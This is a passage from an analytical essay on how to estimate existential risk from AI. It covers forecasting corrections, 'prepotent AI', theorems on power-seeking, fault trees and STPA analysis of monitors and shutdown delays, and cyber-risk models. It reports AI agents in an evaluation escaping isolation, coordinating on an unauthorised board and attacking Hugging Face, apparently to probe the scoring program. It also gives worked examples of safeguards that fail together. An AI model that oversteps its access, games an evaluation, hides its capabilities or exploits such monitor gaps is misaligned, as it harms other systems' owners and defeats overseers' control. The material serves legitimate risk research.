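A scientific report can supply only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. Suppose a report puts this at one in a billion and there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw. Suppose also that, if it does, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The corrected probability is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

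or about one in a million. This is a thousand times the report's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

When most of the estimated risk comes from the chance that the calculation is wrong, a lower calculated probability barely changes the estimate. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the Earth. With the same assumptions about error, replacing one in a billion with 10⁻⁴⁰ still gives an overall risk of one in a million.

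A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Serious mistakes also happen when the stakes are high. In 1954 an American nuclear test released 15 megatons of energy instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because the designers had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium.

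The chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues admit this, and recommend repeating the calculations and finding independent arguments for the same conclusion. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is one in a million. The safety case for black holes at the Large Hadron Collider used three arguments, so that the later ones would still give some assurance if the earlier ones failed.

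Estimates of AI risk are usually high enough that a one-in-a-thousand chance of error would hardly change them, but it would be strange to be 99.9% sure that a six-step argument about events decades away was sound. Suppose there is an even chance that the argument behind Carlsmith's 5% estimate is flawed. The corrected estimate is 3% if the risk in that case is 1%, and 12.5% if it is 20%. The correction can therefore raise or lower a moderate estimate, and its size depends on the risk if the argument is flawed, which the argument itself cannot provide.

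The correction could also explain the gap between the superforecasters' two answers. If they saw a one-in-five chance that the six premises left out something important, and a 5% risk in that case, the correction would raise 0.2% to about 1.2%. That is close to the 1% they gave directly, although there is no evidence that they reasoned this way.

Narayanan and Kapoor are more sceptical. They argue that no model can give the probability that it is itself wrong, or the risk of extinction if it is, so a forecaster who allows for error must guess both.

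### Guesses as grounds for policy

Narayanan and Kapoor call subjective probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". They read participants' explanations from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer. They do not object to numerical forecasts in general. In the preface to the 2026 reissue, they note that Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, and say they do not think forecasters intend to mislead. But they consider today's extinction estimates no more rigorous than those of 2024.

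Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record cannot support a forecaster's unexplained estimate of a very rare risk, because overestimates of such risks are impossible to detect in practice. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, identifying the better forecaster would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and a trillion with the Brier score.

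That is too strong, because the huge numbers come from mixing rare events with ordinary ones. Suppose a test contained only rare events, 300 of them, all independent and each with a one-in-a-million chance of happening. If each instead had a 1% chance, the probability that none would happen would be only about 5%, so seeing none would be good evidence that the second forecaster's numbers were too high. The remaining difficulty is finding 300 independent rare events similar enough to extinction from AI that skill at forecasting them implies skill at forecasting extinction.

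The objection about policy applies however forecasts are scored. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, unlike a person betting on a horse race. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal democracy should not impose such restrictions on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a rule against releasing AI models openly. The rule would burden the people and companies that benefit from open models, and "a group of forecasters thinks the risk is 5%" is not a reason they could examine or dispute.

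One reply is that governments cannot avoid making such judgements. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers, who also had no large statistical trials to rely on, had warned against the launch. The essay argues that people have to work with rough and contested probabilities when doing nothing is one of the options. Carlsmith similarly writes that attempts to influence the future often express "bets" about it, even when nobody states a forecast.

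Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that officials would value at $100 trillion. On a simple comparison of costs and benefits, the rule is worth adopting if the risk is above

$10 billion / (0.1 × $100 trillion) = 0.1%

Officials who reject the rule because it costs too much are therefore acting as if the risk were below 0.1%, and they too owe the public an explanation. Their decision does not imply a probability if they have another reason, such as doubting that the rule would work or thinking that it violates somebody's rights. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay similarly pointed out that their claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk is also a forecast, so the uncertainty they describe applies to it.

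Another reader pointed out that an extinction probability for AI has no obvious baseline to show what would happen without safety measures, a problem the replies leave open. With climate change, forecasters can imagine companies carrying on as usual and then add measures to reduce emissions. But AI companies already work on making their systems controllable, partly because customers want products that do what they ask. Without an agreed baseline, two people who both give 5% may be assuming very different amounts of safety work.

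### Numbers and words

Officials who distrust numerical probabilities can describe a risk in words, but people may understand the same words differently. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately thought the plan had about a 30% chance of success. Friedman, Baker and colleagues recount in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* that the Chiefs told President Kennedy in a report that it had "a fair chance". The report's author meant that the chances were not very good, but Kennedy took the phrase as encouragement.

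Friedman and colleagues measured how much information such words lose. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people had made between 2011 and 2015 in a geopolitical forecasting tournament. They rounded each forecast to the middle of the range that a verbal label would cover and calculated the Brier scores again. On a scale with three equal steps, for example, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%. The table shows how much rounding raised the average error:

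| Scale | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven steps, following 2015 US intelligence guidelines | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal steps | 1.9% | 40% |
| Three equal steps | 12% | 236% |
| Two equal steps | 31% | 562% |

A few questions with very large increases in error raised the superforecasters' averages, but their median error still rose by 142% on the two-step scale. The best forecasters lost the most accuracy because they had made distinctions that the coarser scales erased. If someone gives an event a 2% chance and it does not happen, the Brier score is 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to about 17%, the middle of the lowest of three steps, raises the score to 0.028.

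Most forecasters lost very little accuracy when their numbers were replaced with a well-designed set of seven phrases, but those phrases would still hide the disagreement about AI. The US guidelines use the same terms, such as "remote", for chances of 1% to 5%, and Friedman and colleagues also put everything below 1% in that group. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.38% and its AI experts put it at 3%, so both estimates would get the same label despite differing by a factor of eight.

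This does not show that either estimate is accurate. Friedman and colleagues studied forecasts made an average of 76 days before the questions closed, about events whose outcomes could later be checked. The study provides good evidence that forecasters can make fine distinctions about the near future, but no evidence about whether they can tell a 0.4% chance from a 3% chance for an event by 2100.

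People can also misread numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about technology because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. They say the figure was about a thousand times higher than they would accept from an optimist. They think experts put precise-looking numbers on vague fears, and policymakers then turn those numbers back into vague fears.

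Khan's figure at least exposed the misunderstanding, which the phrase "a modest risk" would not have done. Publishing the reasoning behind a number also partly provides the explanation that Narayanan and Kapoor ask for. A government that wanted to restrict open releases could say which of Carlsmith's premises the rule would make less likely, and by roughly how much. The affected companies could then challenge that claim, even if nobody agreed on the probability of extinction.

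## Reasoning from the properties of AI systems

Critch and Krueger define a property that a future AI system might have, ask what would happen to people if somebody deployed such a system, and then look for present research that could make the worst outcomes less likely. A fire inspector reasons in much the same way, and can call a crowded hall with one narrow exit dangerous without predicting a fire. This reasoning requires neither a date nor a probability for every step, whereas Carlsmith assigns a probability to each of his premises.

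### Prepotent AI

The property they chose is "prepotence". An AI system or technology is prepotent if deploying it would transform humanity's habitat, currently the Earth, in a way that meets two conditions:

- **At least as impactful as humanity:** the effects would be at least as significant as everything humanity has done to the Earth so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
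- **Unstoppable to humanity:** no group of people alive at the time could stop or reverse the transformation, even if everyone in the group suddenly agreed that they should. Being able to change what form it takes does not count as stopping it.

Cotra's forecast concerns "transformative AI", which roughly matches only the first condition. If a system remade the world economy but governments could still switch it off, it would be transformative but not prepotent. A prepotent system is not necessarily deadly. Critch and Krueger call prepotent AI "misaligned" only when its deployment would bring about conditions in which humans cannot survive.

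Neither condition refers to intelligence. A system that outdid the world's best scientists and engineers put together might well be prepotent, but so might one with a much narrower ability. A virus can kill an animal without being cleverer than the animal, because the virus only has to get past the immune system. Machines that copied themselves and used up physical resources faster than people could react would be prepotent even if they could do nothing else. A system that could manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources might also be prepotent. The definition also covers any collection of automated decision-making units, whether or not they cooperate, so thousands of programs could be prepotent together even if no single one of them was.

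Prepotence is defined so generally that nobody knows how to measure it. METR can time a person doing a programming task, but it can't test whether all of humanity could stop a system. Critch and Krueger call for a rigorous theory that would let developers recognise prepotence in advance. They add that the theory would have to account for systems that hide what they can do, perhaps because people keep rejecting the ones that look dangerous.

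### The argument from human fragility

Why would an unstoppable transformation of the Earth be likely to kill people? The answer that Critch and Krueger give runs as follows:

1. Humans can live only within narrow limits of temperature, air pressure and radiation, and they need oxygen, liquid water and complex food. Machines already work on the sea floor, in space and on Mars.
2. Most possible future states of the Earth are therefore ones in which humans could not survive.
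3. A prepotent system would change the Earth on a global scale, and people could not stop it.
4. So if nobody makes an effort to keep such a system safe, deploying it will probably lead to a state in which humans cannot survive. More and better coordinated effort would lower the risk.

They accept that any particular route to extinction is unlikely, but the danger comes from the number of routes. If ten independent conditions for human life each had a 10% chance of failing, the chance that at least one would fail would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

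The argument is weakest where it moves from the second step to the fourth. Most possible arrangements of steel and glass would collapse, but most buildings stand because architects do not choose designs at random. Critch and Krueger compare an arbitrary prepotent system to an arbitrary planet, but they also say that real systems would come from a distribution that depends on how much care people take. They decline to estimate how much care is enough. Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" holds that we should expect complex, tightly coupled systems to fail, while studies of highly reliable organisations describe hazardous operations that ran for decades without incident.

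The argument therefore gives good reason to think that survival would take deliberate effort. But someone who thinks companies and governments would make that effort out of ordinary caution can accept all four steps and not be very worried.

### Two tiers of scenarios

Critch and Krueger sort the ways humanity might make this mistake into two tiers. Tier 1 contains the deployment events themselves, which a series of questions about the developers divides into five types. In the first type, no single team is responsible. In the second, a team is responsible but fails to see that the system is prepotent. In the third, the team sees that the system is prepotent but not that it is misaligned. In the last two, the team knows both, and the system is deployed either against its will or with its permission. Each question divides the cases left over from the previous one, so the five types cover every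 possible event of this kind.

In their example of the first type, one group of developers, Group A, runs a powerful AI system that manages machine-learning projects online. The system lacks one important ability, so it is not prepotent. Another group, Group B, publishes an algorithm that anyone may use. Group A's system finds the algorithm, gains the missing ability and becomes prepotent. Both groups might have tested their own work thoroughly and found nothing wrong, because the danger comes from combining the system with the algorithm. Preventing this would take someone whose job is to assess what publicly available algorithms and hardware could do together.

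Tier 2 contains four social conditions that make Tier 1 events more likely: unsafe races between developers, the economic displacement of humans, people growing mentally or physically weaker as they rely on AI, and damage to public discussion of the risk. The list is not meant to be complete.

In the displacement scenario, idealistic founders set up companies that run themselves, at first in fields such as finance and manufacturing. Similar companies in mining, oil and forestry follow and supply the first ones with raw materials. Eventually the companies can trade with one another and grow without human workers or customers. People then have nothing to offer in exchange for clean air or farmland. If people also cannot shut the companies down, the machine economy as a whole is prepotent, and by the argument from fragility its waste and use of resources endanger human life. Since no single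 team built that economy, this is the same type of Tier 1 event as the one involving Groups A and B.

However, people could lose economic leverage without losing control. A government whose citizens had no wages to bargain with could still have courts, police and an army. Critch and Krueger do not explain in detail why these would fail too, which they would have to for the scenario to occur. They do suggest watching whether machine-run firms can obtain everything they need from one another.

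### Back to present research

The last step is to find current work relevant to these scenarios. One of the twenty-nine research directions concerns AI systems that give well-calibrated reports of their own confidence. Critch and Krueger suggest that developers could eventually ask such a system how likely a new AI is to be safe to deploy. In the meantime, a system could shut down or act cautiously whenever it was unsure that people would approve of its next decision.

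The second use looks more realistic than the first. Developers can check calibration on thousands of everyday decisions, but nobody has known prepotent systems to test estimates of prepotence against. Good calibration on ordinary questions might not carry over to prepotence, for the same reasons that a good record in forecasting tournaments may not carry over to questions about extinction.

Safety research can also have serious side effects. Tools that let engineers see inside AI systems could help them catch dangerous ones, but could also help them build far more complex systems than they could otherwise manage. If the tools then stopped working on the most powerful systems, the research would have left humanity worse off. Similarly, a system trained to give explanations that people find convincing learns to deceive them when it has made a mistake.

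Critch and Krueger's reasoning starts from the view that present-day AI does not pose existential risks because it is too limited in its abilities and uses. They wrote that in June 2020, nearly three years before the release of GPT-4, so it is a judgement about the systems of that time. The definition of prepotence has not become outdated in the same way, but people have to apply it again to each new generation of systems.

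### What known laws can show

The engineer Eric Drexler, best known for his work on molecular nanotechnology, gave the name "exploratory engineering" to a related method. The engineer designs something that nobody can yet build, uses only well-established science, and leaves generous margins for error. Space travel is a good illustration. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the equation

gain in speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass / final mass)

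To gain 8 kilometres a second, a rocket whose exhaust leaves at 4 kilometres a second must start out about 7.4 (e²) times as heavy as it ends up. That ratio is hard to achieve but plausible, so the calculation gave good reason to think that rockets could reach orbit. It could not show that anyone would build such a rocket, or that one would reach orbit in 1957, because that depended on governments and money.

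Luke Muehlhauser and Bill Hibbard proposed applying the method to AI in a 2014 article, *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence*. They discuss AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, which no real computer could run. Researchers can still reason about how agents of this kind would behave. For example, an agent that values only its reward signal may do best by seizing control of whatever produces the signal. From such results, designers can learn about problems with a type of goal before anyone has built a machine capable enough for those problems to matter.

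Critch and Krueger's argument that prepotent AI is possible is looser than this. They ask why humans, who evolved, should be unbeatable at controlling their surroundings, and conclude that a prepotent system is probably possible in principle. The argument is reasonable, but it includes no design or calculation. In *If and Then*, the 2007 paper discussed below, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann objects that enthusiasts for new technology often confuse what the laws of nature permit with what people can actually build. Exploratory engineering narrows that gap by working out a design in detail, which a general argument from evolution does not do.

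### A theorem about power

In 2021 Alexander Turner and four colleagues, including Critch, published *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, which gives a formal result on the related question of whether an AI system would tend to keep its options open whatever it was trying to achieve. They used a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward that depends on the state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time.

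Roughly, the theorem compares two actions. Suppose that relabelling the states can turn everything reachable through action 1 into part of what is reachable through action 2. Then, for any way of assigning rewards to states, action 2 is at least as likely as action 1 to be optimal under at least half of the possible reshufflings of those rewards. Here is a small case:

```
start ──> off
start ──> on ──> A
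             ├─> B
             └─> C
```

The agent stays forever in the final state it reaches (off, A, B or C), and it is patient enough that only this state matters. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the final states in 24 ways, and "off" gets the highest reward in 6 of them. In the other 18, or 75%, the best policy is to stay on. If staying on could lead to 99 final states instead of three, the figure would be 99%.

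Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, the best result an agent could get from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. If each outcome's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the average best result is 1/2 from "off", which has only one outcome, and 3/4 from "on", where the agent can pick the best of three. Staying on therefore gives the agent more power in this sense, even if it has no desire for power as such.

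The result is correct, but it rests on counting reward functions, just as the argument from fragility rests on counting states of the Earth. Developers do not pick rewards at random, and a developer who gives "off" the highest reward gets an optimal agent that switches itself off. The count also depends on how the modeller divides up the world. If A, B and C differ only in the colour of a light, and no reward depends on the colour, there are effectively two outcomes, and "on" is optimal for only half of the reward functions. "Power" here means having options, which is very different from having power over people.

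Real AI systems are not optimal agents either. Turner argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, that rewards during training shape a system's behaviour without necessarily becoming its goal. That year, he and Prasad Tadepalli extended the theorem to many non-optimal decision procedures. The extended theorem holds if changing a procedure's settings can redirect it from one outcome to another. In *Power-Seeking Can Be Probable and Predictive for Trained Agents*, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) considered only goals consistent with the rewards a system received in training. They proved, under simplifying assumptions, that a system with such a goal would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation.

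These later results address the complaint about optimality better than the complaint about counting. Krakovna and Kramar still have to assume that training produces a definite goal, and they need some assumption about which of the compatible goals is likely. Only experiments on trained systems can show whether that assumption is good.

### "If" and "then"

Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, criticises the practice of reasoning about technologies that do not exist. His main targets are predictions of radically enhanced humans, but he also uses AI as an example. He calls one pattern "foreshortening the conditional". A writer begins with "if this technology ever becomes possible", moves to a consequence that demands attention, and by the end of the sentence treats the technology as if it were on its way. If people could abolish ageing, for example, they would have to ask whether withholding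 the treatment amounted to murder. In the foreshortened version, anyone who doubts that research will abolish ageing is already an accomplice to murder.

Nordmann's most practical objection is that "ethical concern is a scarce resource", and that people who devote it to incredible futures neglect what is happening now. He contrasts such futures with global warming, where people satisfied themselves that the trend was real before looking for remedies, and did not have to assume any scientific breakthroughs. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that nobody could be sure human-level AI would not exist by 2050, so it was important to consider the possibility that it would. Nordmann thought this made mere uncertainty a reason for concern.

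The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that ethicists who avoided speculation would leave scientific progress without guidance and have to give up some of their most important work. She called the issue of speculation a red herring and argued that people should concentrate on maximising what is most valuable. An unlikely outcome can deserve preparation if it would be bad enough, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis already allows for this.

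Hansson, in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, warns against using this reply too freely. He calls an argument of the form "A can lead to B, and B would be terrible, so do not do A" a mere possibility argument. Such an argument is good enough when someone puts a newly made pistol to his head for fun and a bystander points out that it may be loaded. But almost any action could conceivably end in disaster, and so could refraining from it. In 1969 some people feared that a substance called polywater would convert all the water on Earth into more of itself. Its supposed properties were chemically implausible, and scientists soon showed that it did not exist. Hansson advises looking for possibilities that point the other way, and using science to rule out possibilities where it can.

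Critch and Krueger do fairly well by Nordmann's standard. They keep saying "might", they choose research that builds on existing work, and much of it would be useful even if prepotent AI never arrived, so they waste little of the scarce concern. They also mention that safe and powerful AI could protect humanity from other catastrophes. But they sometimes leave out the earlier conditions in their argument. They write that once the machine economy is prepotent, misalignment is "relatively likely to follow", and a reader can easily forget how much would have to happen first. The definition of prepotence also doesn't support their case for starting immediately, so they rely on a survey of when researchers expect HLMI.

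They do less well by Roache's standard of maximising what is most valuable. Meeting that standard requires comparing different uses of researchers' time, and they decline to rank their twenty-nine directions or to weigh existential safety against other causes. Reasoning from properties cannot make these comparisons alone, because a conditional claim does not show how often its condition will be met.

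That limits what anyone should recommend based on the method. *Speculating about technology in ethics* (Maslen, 2015), an opinion piece published by the Oxford Martin School, argues that the more someone has to speculate about a technology's features, the more the inquiry should stay theoretical. Grunwald similarly accepts speculation about future technology as exploratory philosophy, but not as applied ethics. Funding research into how to recognise a prepotent system seems compatible with this advice, but banning a particular system because it might be prepotent would require evidence about that system.

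Nordmann's test has a difficulty too, because deciding which futures are too incredible to discuss is itself a forecast. In 2007 he counted human-level AI by the middle of the century among them. In the latest AI Impacts survey, the researchers' combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2042. The researchers may be wrong, but if a rule had kept ethicists away from the subject until it looked credible, they would have lost many years of preparation.

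### Have the conditions appeared?

Recent critics apply much the same objection to AI. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, found by searching two databases in September 2024. They report that almost none of the papers discussed the chips, money, infrastructure or politics on which any future AI would depend, and that many described AI as if it developed by itself. They want attention to move from the worst imaginable consequences to the features AI would need for those consequences to occur.

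This criticism is fair for many property arguments, including the machine economy scenario, which describes growth but omits the building of the power stations it would need. The method is still worth keeping, since its purpose is to identify which features would have to be present. The review also leaves out books, blogs and unreviewed reports, where much of the debate takes place.

El Louadi (2025) goes further in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, arguing that sixty years after Good described the intelligence explosion, nobody has observed any of the phenomena that the argument for extinction requires: sustained recursive self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness, or misalignment that is both lethal and intractable. He thinks this long absence should make people more sceptical.

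It should, but only by as much as the absence is surprising. Suppose somebody gives the extinction argument a 20% chance of being right, and thinks that even if it is right, there was a 90% chance of seeing nothing by November 2025, because machines had only just begun to help with AI research. Seeing nothing then lowers the 20% to

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 1) = 18.4%

Most of the sixty years count for very little, since no machine of the time could have improved itself.

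El Louadi's evidence on self-improvement is also out of date. He notes that yearly gains on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending on research rose, but gains on a test have to shrink as scores approach 100%. He also finds no break in the trend, but his data end in the third quarter of 2025, just before the speed-up at Anthropic. METR tentatively attributes most of that speed-up to the company's use of its own AI. The strict version of the claim still holds, because Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback loop is probably not yet self-sustaining. But the claim that AI progress depends entirely on human effort and spending is much harder to defend than it was.

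On autonomy, the clearest test came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring program worked. If so, they sought access to somebody else's computers as a means to an end, the sort of behaviour that Turner and colleagues' theorem concerns, though one incident cannot show how common it is.

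The agents killed nobody, and OpenAI moved to contain them, so they were not prepotent. But according to OpenAI's technical report, the company did not identify its own agents as the likely attackers until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. The definition of prepotence concerns whether people could stop a system if they all agreed to, but during the attack the people who could have stopped these agents did not know they needed to.

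## Tracing how harm could occur, step by step

To stop a dangerous AI system, people have to notice what it is doing, work out who runs it, decide to act and send a command that arrives in time. Nobody has statistics on how often humanity loses control of AI, but a company can measure how often its monitors miss a harmful action or how long its staff take to respond to an alarm. When safety engineers have no accident record for a whole system, they similarly break a possible accident into events and conditions and examine each one.

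Nuclear power is the standard example. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) describes the 1975 Reactor Safety Study as the first large-scale use of this approach to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure. There had been too few meltdowns to estimate their frequency directly, so engineers estimated how often pumps, valves and operators failed, and worked out which combinations of failures would damage a reactor's core. Carlsmith's chain of premises about power-seeking AI has a similar form, but his premises are much broader and harder to check than the failure of a pump.

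### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree works backwards from an accident. The analyst writes the accident at the top, lists what could directly cause it, does the same for each cause, and stops at events whose frequency somebody can measure or estimate. Two kinds of junction, called gates, connect the events. At an AND gate, everything below must happen for the event above to happen. At an OR gate, any one thing below is enough. If the events are independent and have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

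AND: p₁ × p₂ × …

OR: 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

Suppose an AI coding agent inside a company sometimes attempts a harmful change to the company's software. Three safeguards are meant to stop it: an automated monitor, a human reviewer and a sandbox, which limits what the agent's programs can reach. Each fails one time in ten.

```
harmful change takes effect
└── AND
    ├── monitor misses it           1 in 10
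    ├── reviewer approves it        1 in 10
    └── sandbox fails to contain it 1 in 10
```

If the failures are independent, a harmful attempt gets through 0.1³ of the time, or one time in a thousand. Even without numbers, the tree shows the smallest sets of failures that would be enough for an accident. Here the only such set is the failure of all three safeguards. If the reviewer could also switch off the sandbox, one person's mistake could remove two safeguards.

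An event tree works forwards from a single starting event and branches each time a safeguard might succeed or fail. Suppose the agent attempts a harmful change ten times a year. A reviewer blocks 90% of the attempts. When one gets past the reviewer, staff undo it within an hour 80% of the time, undo it after some damage 15% of the time, and never manage to undo it 5% of the time:

| Outcome | Times a year |
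|---|---|
| Reviewer blocks the change | 9 |
| Staff undo it within an hour | 0.8 |
| Staff undo it after some damage | 0.15 |
| Nobody can undo it | 0.05 |

The worst outcome happens about once in twenty years. Each probability in an event tree is conditional on what has already happened, so the analyst can give a late response a lower chance of working than an early one.

### When safeguards fail together

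The figure of one in a thousand depends on the three safeguards failing independently. Suppose they all rely on one list of actions that the company considers dangerous, and the list is out of date in a way that defeats all three in one attempt out of fifty. Each safeguard still fails one time in ten overall, so it must fail in about 8.2% of the other attempts. The chance that all three fail is then

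0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082³ ≈ 2.05%

This is about twenty times the original figure, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. Adding a fourth safeguard that relies on the same list would lower the risk only to about 2.00%. Making the shared cause half as common would nearly halve the risk.

Testing the safeguards one at a time would not reveal the problem, since each fails one time in ten with or without a shared cause. The company would have to test them together. In 150 joint tests, it could expect the safeguards to all fail together about three times, with less than a 5% chance of never seeing this happen. But the shared cause has to be able to show up in the tests, and such tests are hard to design for people who don't yet suspect that the list is out of date.

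Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts and report that most current models of AI risk assume the quantities in them are independent, which they say "is rarely justified". An AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection, so several steps of an attack become easier at once. Modelling these links is laborious, since five quantities form 10 pairs that might be linked and ten form 45. If the modeller has to guess the strength of each link, the guesses may add more uncertainty than they remove. Jackson and colleagues therefore argue for models with few parts.

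### Looking for unsafe commands

Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, did much to draw AI developers' attention to these methods. They reviewed techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and selected ten that AI companies could use to assess catastrophic risks. They warned that these techniques would seem obvious to risk managers in other industries and would not be sufficient for AI.

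They left fault trees and event trees off their list, although in 2017 researchers had drawn both for a takeover by superintelligent AI. They thought the trees might be too simple to use alone, because an AI catastrophe would involve technical, economic and political events that affect one another. They did recommend the "bow tie", a diagram with the risk in the middle, its causes on one side, its consequences on the other and safeguards on both. They also included system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), though with their mildest level of endorsement.

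STPA treats safety as a problem of control. Accidents happen when the people and machines in charge of a process fail to keep it within safe limits, and this is possible even if every part works as its designers intended. An analysis has four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent, and the hazards, meaning the states of the system that could lead to those losses.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to whom, and what information comes back.
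3. For each command, work out when it would be unsafe to leave it out, to give it, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. Trace how each of these unsafe control actions could come about.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to a coding agent that an AI company uses internally. They had no access to a real company, so they reconstructed a typical one from published safety frameworks, risk reports, regulations and research. In their control structure, the software engineers and the agent can both change the company's code, and a safety team oversees them.

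One unsafe control action they found was the safety team shutting down the agent only after it had done something harmful. They traced this to two possible causes. The team may see the problem but have to wait for the organisation to approve a shutdown, or the warning may sit in a queue before it reaches anyone. They also question whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is short enough. An agent that acted every ten seconds would take 180 actions in that time, even if the monitor never missed anything.

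Nothing has broken in this example, so an analyst who listed only broken parts would miss the problem. An analyst could add "the shutdown command arrives too late" to a fault tree, but people are more likely to think of it when they go through every command, as in STPA. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) similarly found that the method can identify causes that less structured analysis may miss. He also noted that the leading AI companies had all published safety frameworks, but that none of the frameworks described in detail a structured way of finding hazards.

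Using related methods, Carlucci and colleagues found somebody in the published material with the authority to expand an AI system's deployment, but nobody with matching authority to restrict it. They note that companies may have such a person without saying so publicly. They also describe how controls could weaken together during ordinary work. Staff grant more exceptions to the rules, delete alarms that have never caught anything and review more code with the same number of people. Each change is reasonable on its own, but all of them loosen control in response to the same pressure to get work done. If each safeguard in the fault tree came to fail one time in five instead of one in ten, the risk would rise eightfold even without a sudden shared failure.

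A new AI model could cause the same problem overnight if the company had adjusted its monitors to the old one.

Carlucci and colleagues produced lists of hazards, unsafe control actions and ways controls could decay. They attached no probabilities because, they explain, there is no agreed way to divide loss of control into measurable steps, no catastrophic case has occurred, and tests of whether AI systems are inclined to misbehave are still immature. They did not rank the hazards either, because they thought a ranking based on public documents would look more reliable than it was. They have not confirmed that any of the hazards occur in practice, and they say other analysts would probably produce a different list. The results are best used as questions for a company to answer about itself.

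In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) developed prompts to help analysts find AI-related causes of lost control. They tried the prompts on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. They covered only a simple arrangement with a single control loop, while existential safety is mostly about harder cases. They did not fully address groups of AI agents, systems that modify their own training, or situations in which nobody is in charge, and they call it an open question whether the method would work for artificial general intelligence.

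### Risk estimates in wide bands

Probabilistic risk assessment, which grew out of spaceflight and nuclear power, does assign numbers to risks. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why its usual methods don't transfer easily to AI. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers and combine their failure rates, but nobody can divide a neural network into parts like that. An AI system may also develop failure modes that its designers never considered. The paper compares the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

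Their framework therefore starts from a system's features instead of its parts. Assessors go through its capabilities, specialist knowledge, tools and access, and the areas of life it could affect. For each feature, they consider what harm could follow if the system were very good at something, or if it were bad at it. They trace paths forwards from the features to harm in society, and backwards from possible harms to the features that would enable them. The evidence can come from tests, inspection of the system's internal workings, experience with similar systems and expert judgement. A workbook then combines the estimates into a report card, and the assessors have to write down their assumptions.

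The estimates are deliberately coarse. Where there is little past data, assessors choose one range for the likelihood of a harm and another for its severity, each spanning, for example, a factor of ten. Suppose they put the yearly chance of an accident between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and the number of deaths between 1,000 and 10,000. The expected number of deaths is then between 1 and 100 a year. If they had instead calculated the likelihood from the probabilities of three steps, each uncertain by a factor of ten, the likelihood alone could span a factor of a thousand. Assessors can use such ranges to tell a trivial risk from a serious one, but not to tell whether a new safeguard has cut a risk by a third.

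### Putting a price on AI-assisted cyberattacks

Cybercrime has much better data than loss of control, which makes it a good place to test whether AI risk models can be more precise. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The basic formula is the same for each:

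expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 criminals each make ten attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected loss is $10 million a year. If AI raises each of these four numbers by 50%, the loss becomes about 5.1 times as large (1.5⁴). Errors multiply too, so if each number could be off by a factor of two, the total could be off by a factor of 16.

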